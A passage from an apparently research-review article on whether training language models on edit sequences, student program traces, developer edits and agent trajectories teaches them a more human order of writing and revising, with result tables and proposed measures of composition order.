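| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.4% | 38.5% | 64.2% | 82.7% |
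| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion | 50.2% | 49.7% | 81.4% | 89.6% |

On the first attempt, the two largest models did no better with edits. With 50 attempts, every model gained between 8 and 25 percentage points, so the main benefit was more varied attempts. Two tiny models that the researchers built improved on the first attempt from 9.1% to 12.8% and from 11.3% to 13.4%, although the margins of error were up to 2.6 points. On MBPP, another set of short problems, all six models improved on the first attempt.

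Some of the extra variety may come from how the researchers prepared the data. The models trained on whole programs were trained about ten times on the same version of each program, whereas the others were trained on five versions. When the researchers tried one, five and ten sequences per program on the tiny models, five worked best. A fairer comparison might also train the whole-program models on five versions of each program, for instance with different variable names.

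The linter's error checks improved the results. In a control experiment, the software removed random lines without checking for errors, which gave about the same number of edits per program. The tiny models trained on these sequences scored 4.5% and 6.0% on HumanEval, compared with 6.4% and 8.4% when trained on the linter's sequences. (These scores are lower than those above because the researchers sampled more randomly.) A good division into edits therefore helps a model learn, but a linter can supply it without any record of human work.

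Piterbarg, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) added the state of the file in a later dataset, *D3*. They applied LintSeq to 850,000 Python files, which gave 8 billion tokens of examples. Each example includes a goal, the current contents of the file and the edits that follow, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a rationale for it. This is much closer to an agent's situation, because the model receives the file it is adding to. Training on D3 before their final training improved the scores of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by 3 to 6 percentage points on tests of writing and repairing code. The models were especially good at completing programs that a person had begun. However, the order of the edits again came from LintSeq rather than from the people who wrote the files.

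### A model that moves a cursor

Diab's Reviser, the model that writes with a cursor, needs a different kind of example. It can insert a token at the cursor, delete the token to its left, move the cursor, or stop. A single move covers a power of two, from 1 to 512 positions, so longer distances take several moves. The model predicts each action from the record of its earlier actions, without seeing the resulting text directly, and a simple program carries the actions out.

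Suppose a draft has 200 tokens and the tenth should be "four" instead of "three". The cursor starts at the end and has to go back 190 positions, which takes six moves (128, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2). The model then deletes the old token, inserts the new one and stops, for a total of nine actions. A model that rewrites the whole draft needs 200 tokens.

Diab compared editing with rewriting by training two models on the same pairs of drafts and improved versions. Reviser-Edit learned to make the changes with the cursor, and the other model learned to write out the improved version. On CoEdIT, a set of tasks on grammar, paraphrase and neutral wording, Reviser-Edit's SARI score was 7.2 points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million. SARI runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words a system adds, deletes and keeps match a human edit. Reviser-Edit also took a third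 as many steps.

Most of Reviser-Edit's lead came from changing less of the draft. On the tasks about neutral wording, it scored 66.5 and 68.7 at the two sizes, while the rewriter scored 49.0 and 57.2. Returning the draft unchanged would have scored 69.1. The rewriter corrected grammar more accurately. It also left unchanged 41% and 48% of the already improved CoEdIT texts, which needed no changes, compared with 31% and 33% for Reviser-Edit.

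The examples for Reviser-Edit don't contain a human order either. Software compared each draft with its improved version and listed the differences from the last to the first. That order is convenient because a change near the end doesn't shift the text before it, but nobody observed a writer working that way.

### Testing different orders of writing

Diab also tested the order of writing directly, starting with a 100-million-parameter version of Reviser that had learned to write texts in random order. Diab continued its training on 34 variants of the same texts, for about 84 million tokens each. Some variants differed only in the order of writing, and the others added mistakes and their corrections.

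In the basic variant, a generator types the next token with a probability of 82% and otherwise jumps to a part of the text that is still missing. Other variants jump more or less often. Two more imitate people, using CoAuthor, a collection of keystroke records from people who wrote with suggestions from a language model. Diab adjusted the generator in one of these until its runs and jumps resembled those of the CoAuthor writers. In the other, a small neural network learned from their records which token to write next.

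After training, each model continued 1,000 texts from the web. The table gives the number of cursor moves per token and the perplexity, which measures how surprising an older model, GPT-2, found the results (lower is more predictable). The last column gives the share of comparisons in which two AI judges, Claude and Codex, preferred the text to one from the basic variant:

| Order in training | Moves per token | Perplexity | Preferred by Claude / Codex |
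|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0 | 16.3 | 74.0% / 75.5% |
| Statistics fitted to people | 0.010 | 17.0 | 77.8% / 79.5% |
| Network trained on people's orders | 0.026 | 18.6 | 79.5% / 79.0% |
| 10% chance of a jump | 0.089 | 22.5 | 66.2% / 65.0% |
| 18% chance of a jump (basic variant) | 0.205 | 26.4 | Not applicable |
| 30% chance of a jump | 0.217 | 28.7 | 50.5% / 44.0% |

The models with human-like orders hardly moved the cursor, and they wrote about as well as the left-to-right model. When Diab repeated one run exactly, its perplexity changed by about 2 and the judges' scores by 4 to 10 points, so the first three rows of the table can't be ranked. But the decline with frequent jumps is much larger than those changes. Jumping did teach the models one useful skill, which was filling holes in a partly written text. They filled 14% of the holes with no jumps in training and 42% with a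 30% chance of a jump.

One interpretation is that people already write almost from left to right. The CoAuthor writers completed 36 tokens in a row on average and jumped about twice per 100 tokens, so a model that copied their order would draft much as it does now. This seems right for the order of writing within a paragraph, but we can't tell from the experiment whether a human order helps with early commitment.

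The texts were too short for that. Each had at most 292 tokens, and a short essay's introduction can be that long. The model was also given the first 35 tokens as a prompt, and no training example changed them, so it was never trained to revise an opening. The judges looked for fluency and coherence with the prompt, and had no reason to check whether an introduction matched a conclusion 2,000 words later.

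Diab's method also left out most of the revision. It used keystroke records to sort the tokens of the final text by when the writer completed them, and it dropped everything the writer had deleted. Someone who drafts an introduction and replaces it at the end then looks the same as someone who leaves it blank until the end. The model would learn to write the body with no introduction in front of it, although the writer had one there. This can discard much of the work. Le and colleagues logged the writing of graduate students, who deleted more than half as many words as they added. The CoAuthor records also include the language model's suggestions, which arrive as finished runs of text and make the order look more left-to-right than the person's own typing.

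In the variants with corrections, which came closer to revision, the generator typed a wrong token, then deleted it and typed the right one. Perplexity was 25.6 when it corrected each mistake immediately, 30.4 when it wrote three more tokens first, and 34.6 when it left all the mistakes until the text was complete. So a small model learned immediate corrections better than late ones. But the mistakes were random words that were wrong from the start, whereas an introduction may look fine until the later sections show that it isn't.

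In normal use, all but 15 of the 68,526 deletions by Reviser models with this training removed the token the model had just written. This resembles a writer trying out words at the end of an unfinished sentence, and has little in common with going back to revise earlier passages. Diab suggests that the results with jumps were weak because the invented orders don't show the model why to move. These findings all come from one small model with one run per variant, and larger models might benefit more.

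### Programs that people wrote and rewrote

Programmers have published a huge number of changes through version control systems such as Git, which save successive versions of a project. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) trains a model on 87 billion tokens of these changes, along with 30 million examples of a programmer's next edit. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* converts changes that programmers proposed on GitHub into string replacements. People decided what to change, but a saved change contains only the difference between two versions. If a programmer wrote a function, deleted it and tried another design before saving a version, the record contains only the last design.

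Students' work is more revealing because teaching software often saves every attempt. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses nine years of data from Pencil Code, a website where beginners write small programs, such as one that draws a snowman. Each trace contains every version that a student ran, in order and with timestamps. The researchers further trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on three kinds of data: the real traces, the final programs alone, and artificial traces generated from the final programs by a method similar to LintSeq.

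They also measured the backtracking ratio, which is the share of a student's edits that make the program less like its final version. If a student's successive versions are 8, 5, 6, 2 and 0 edits away from the final program, one of the four changes increases the distance, so the ratio is 0.25. A LintSeq sequence always has a ratio of zero because every edit adds lines that belong in the final program.

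The model trained on real traces backtracked more for assignments and students with more real backtracking. The match was closest for assignments that appeared often in the training data, and slightly weaker for students absent from that data. The model trained on invented traces reproduced only small additions, the one type of edit in its data. These results are the best evidence so far that records of human work can teach a model a more human process.

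Training on real traces also improved some results. Ross and colleagues gave the models programs that had crashed, along with the student's earlier attempts, and let them continue. Models trained on real traces ended with a program that ran in 60% to 64% of continuations, compared with 39% to 45% for models trained on invented traces. A second kind of invented trace, in which edits could add or delete any number of lines anywhere, led to only 40% or 41%, so including deletions in the data was not enough. Ross and colleagues think the invented traces did worse because their edits treat all lines alike, while some parts of a program, such as function definitions, are more likely to need repair.

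How far this result extends is unclear. The experiment covers short programs and a small model, and a program that runs may still draw the wrong picture. The traces also record only the versions a student ran, not the order in which the student typed lines between runs. And beginners aren't obvious models of good composition. Other work on student records, such as *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026), aims to simulate learners, including their mistakes. Ross and colleagues partly got around beginners' weaknesses by replacing a student's identifier with that of a student who wrote many programs and seldom backtracked. More of the continuations then ran, but they resembled the original student's final program less.

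### How developers edit code from a model

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,600 edits from professional work, in which 1,141 developers changed code that a model had suggested and they had accepted. Finished files wouldn't contain these edits, but the researchers' code editor extension saved the current file whenever a developer paused for a second. From these saved files, they extracted the successive versions of each suggestion, a median of four per suggestion.

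The developers seldom reworked a suggestion at length. They abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the code altogether. In 36% of cases, the developer had written less than 5% of the final code. Among the saved versions, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted details such as names and values. A model trained on this record might learn to keep or discard a draft quickly, as people do when somebody else wrote it.

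Liang and colleagues trained six small models to predict the final version from the suggestion and the developer's first edit. They then tested them on 15 problems with known answers, alongside larger models without this training:

| Model | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the edits | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, trained on the edits | 0.51 |

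The larger models understood the developers' intentions better, but 71% of their errors undid what the developer had just done. In one example, the developer added a comment, and DeepSeek removed it and rewrote the loop. On average, the larger models changed 3.5 lines unnecessarily, while the models trained on human edits changed 1.5. This training seems to reduce over-editing, although in 26% of their errors the trained models left the code unchanged. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 problems.

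This training doesn't test composition order, because the models had to predict the final version without the steps in between. The dataset does contain those steps, so it could be used to train a model to make one edit at a time. But each record follows a single suggestion, so it wouldn't show a developer finishing one module and going back to change the design of another.

A complete record needs every keystroke and every movement between files. For p(doom)'s *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, 25 people let an extension record their edits character by character over six months, along with their navigation and commands. The extension also saves undo actions and cursor movements, according to its description, p-doom's *crowd-code*. Such a record would show someone writing line 380, jumping to line 3 to add an import and jumping back. But recordings of 25 people are very little data compared with the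 millions of finished programs that a language model is trained on.

### What an agent's record would teach

Agent trajectories are easier to collect in large numbers. Unlike the other records, they include the test results, error messages and file views that came before each edit. These can show why the writer moved to another part of the file, which an invented order of edits doesn't. For example, a trajectory may show a failed test, then a search for the cause, then a change to the first lines of the file.

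*3DCodeFactory* (2026) describes how developers turn such runs into training data. Its researchers ran a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code to produce programs that draw 3D scenes. A model that trains on these runs learns to predict what the agent wrote, but not the tools' outputs. To keep the model from imitating failed tool calls or repetitive reasoning, the researchers also didn't train it to predict turns that contained them. They cut long runs at the points where the harness had compressed the conversation. If the agent rewrote its opening after such a point, the training example may contain the revision without the full draft that made it necessary.

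A model trained this way learns from the agent's habits, in the format of one harness. If the agent drafts nearly everything in one edit, as GPT 5.4 did in ProgramBench, the new model will probably learn to do the same and patch the result afterwards. Training only on successful runs wouldn't change this, because a test of the final program doesn't depend on the order in which it was written. It might even strengthen the habit, if runs in which the agent reorganised its code were longer and more often ran out of budget.

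Models can also pick up the format of the edits they train on. Ronacher suspects that training in Claude Code, or something like it, led newer Claude models to misuse another agent's edit tool. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) studies the problem more generally. It trained Qwen3-8B on a collection of agent trajectories, then renamed the actions and tools in the tests to find out whether the model had learned what the tools do or only what its training calls looked like. A similar test for edit order would give the trained model string replacement in one run and patches in another. If the model revised its openings with only one of them, it would have learned a routine for that tool.

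Records of edits might still teach models a more human order of writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, unlike some other agents, built its programs gradually, so a developer could choose a teacher that revises. Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained a sudoku model that learned to erase failed guesses because its training records contained each erasure and the contradiction that led to it. A language model might learn to do the same with programs or essays if it saw enough trajectories in which an agent discovers a bad early decision and undoes it. Agents could also surpass their teachers through reinforcement learning if the reward depended on good structure at the end of a long project.

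Training on agent data is already common, and it now also happens at earlier stages of a model's development. *Davinci-dev* applies it between general training and final training, using large amounts of data that imitate how an agent navigates, edits and tests a project. But nobody seems to have measured whether training on agent trajectories makes a model's order of writing more or less like a person's, so we don't know whether it makes early commitment better or worse.

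### How to measure composition order

The measurements would take little effort, since researchers can replay an agent's edits, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues did for ProgramBench. One simple measure is how far into a run the opening last changes. If a run has $n$ edits and the last one to change the first section is number $a$, the measure is $a/n$.

Another compares the order of the sections on the page with the order in which the writer produced them. For each pair of sections, we check whether the one that comes first on the page was also written first. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, then

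$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

which is 1 for a text written from front to back and −1 for one written from back to front. We can calculate it once with the time of each section's first draft and once with the time of its last version.

Suppose that three writers each produce a report with five sections of equal length, one section per edit. The first writes it in order and stops. The second leaves the introduction until last. The third writes everything in order and then replaces the introduction:

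| Measure | In order | Introduction last | In order, then a new introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last change to the opening | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tau$ for first drafts | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $\tau$ for last versions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of written text later removed | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The two values of $\tau$ together distinguish all three writers, but no single measure does. Small repairs can distort the first measure, because an agent that fixes a typo in the title at the end of its run gets a score of 1. A better measure would count only changes to the claims in an essay, or to the structure of the data in a program. For code, *EditFlow* (2026) offers a finer comparison. It pairs the edits in a saved change and records which edit a developer would perceive as coming first, so researchers could count how often an agent makes the same two edits in the same order.

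Data already exists for comparing how agents and people edit. *SWE-chat* contains 6,000 real sessions with coding agents and 355,000 tool calls, and keystroke logs record people's edits. But a difference between agents and people wouldn't show the effect of training, because their tasks would differ. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train separate copies of one model on invented edits, human edits and agent trajectories, then give every copy the same tools and tasks.

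The tasks should also give the model a reason to revise. While writing the fourth section, the model could read a new document that contradicts the obvious thesis in half the tasks and supports it in the other half. A model that has learned when to go back would change its introduction only if the document contradicted the thesis. Readers who haven't seen the edits could judge whether the introduction fits the rest of the report. Some models might write a good introduction on the first try because they had worked out the argument in hidden reasoning. Their edits would look like those of a writer who never revises, so the experiment would need to record the reasoning or limit its length.
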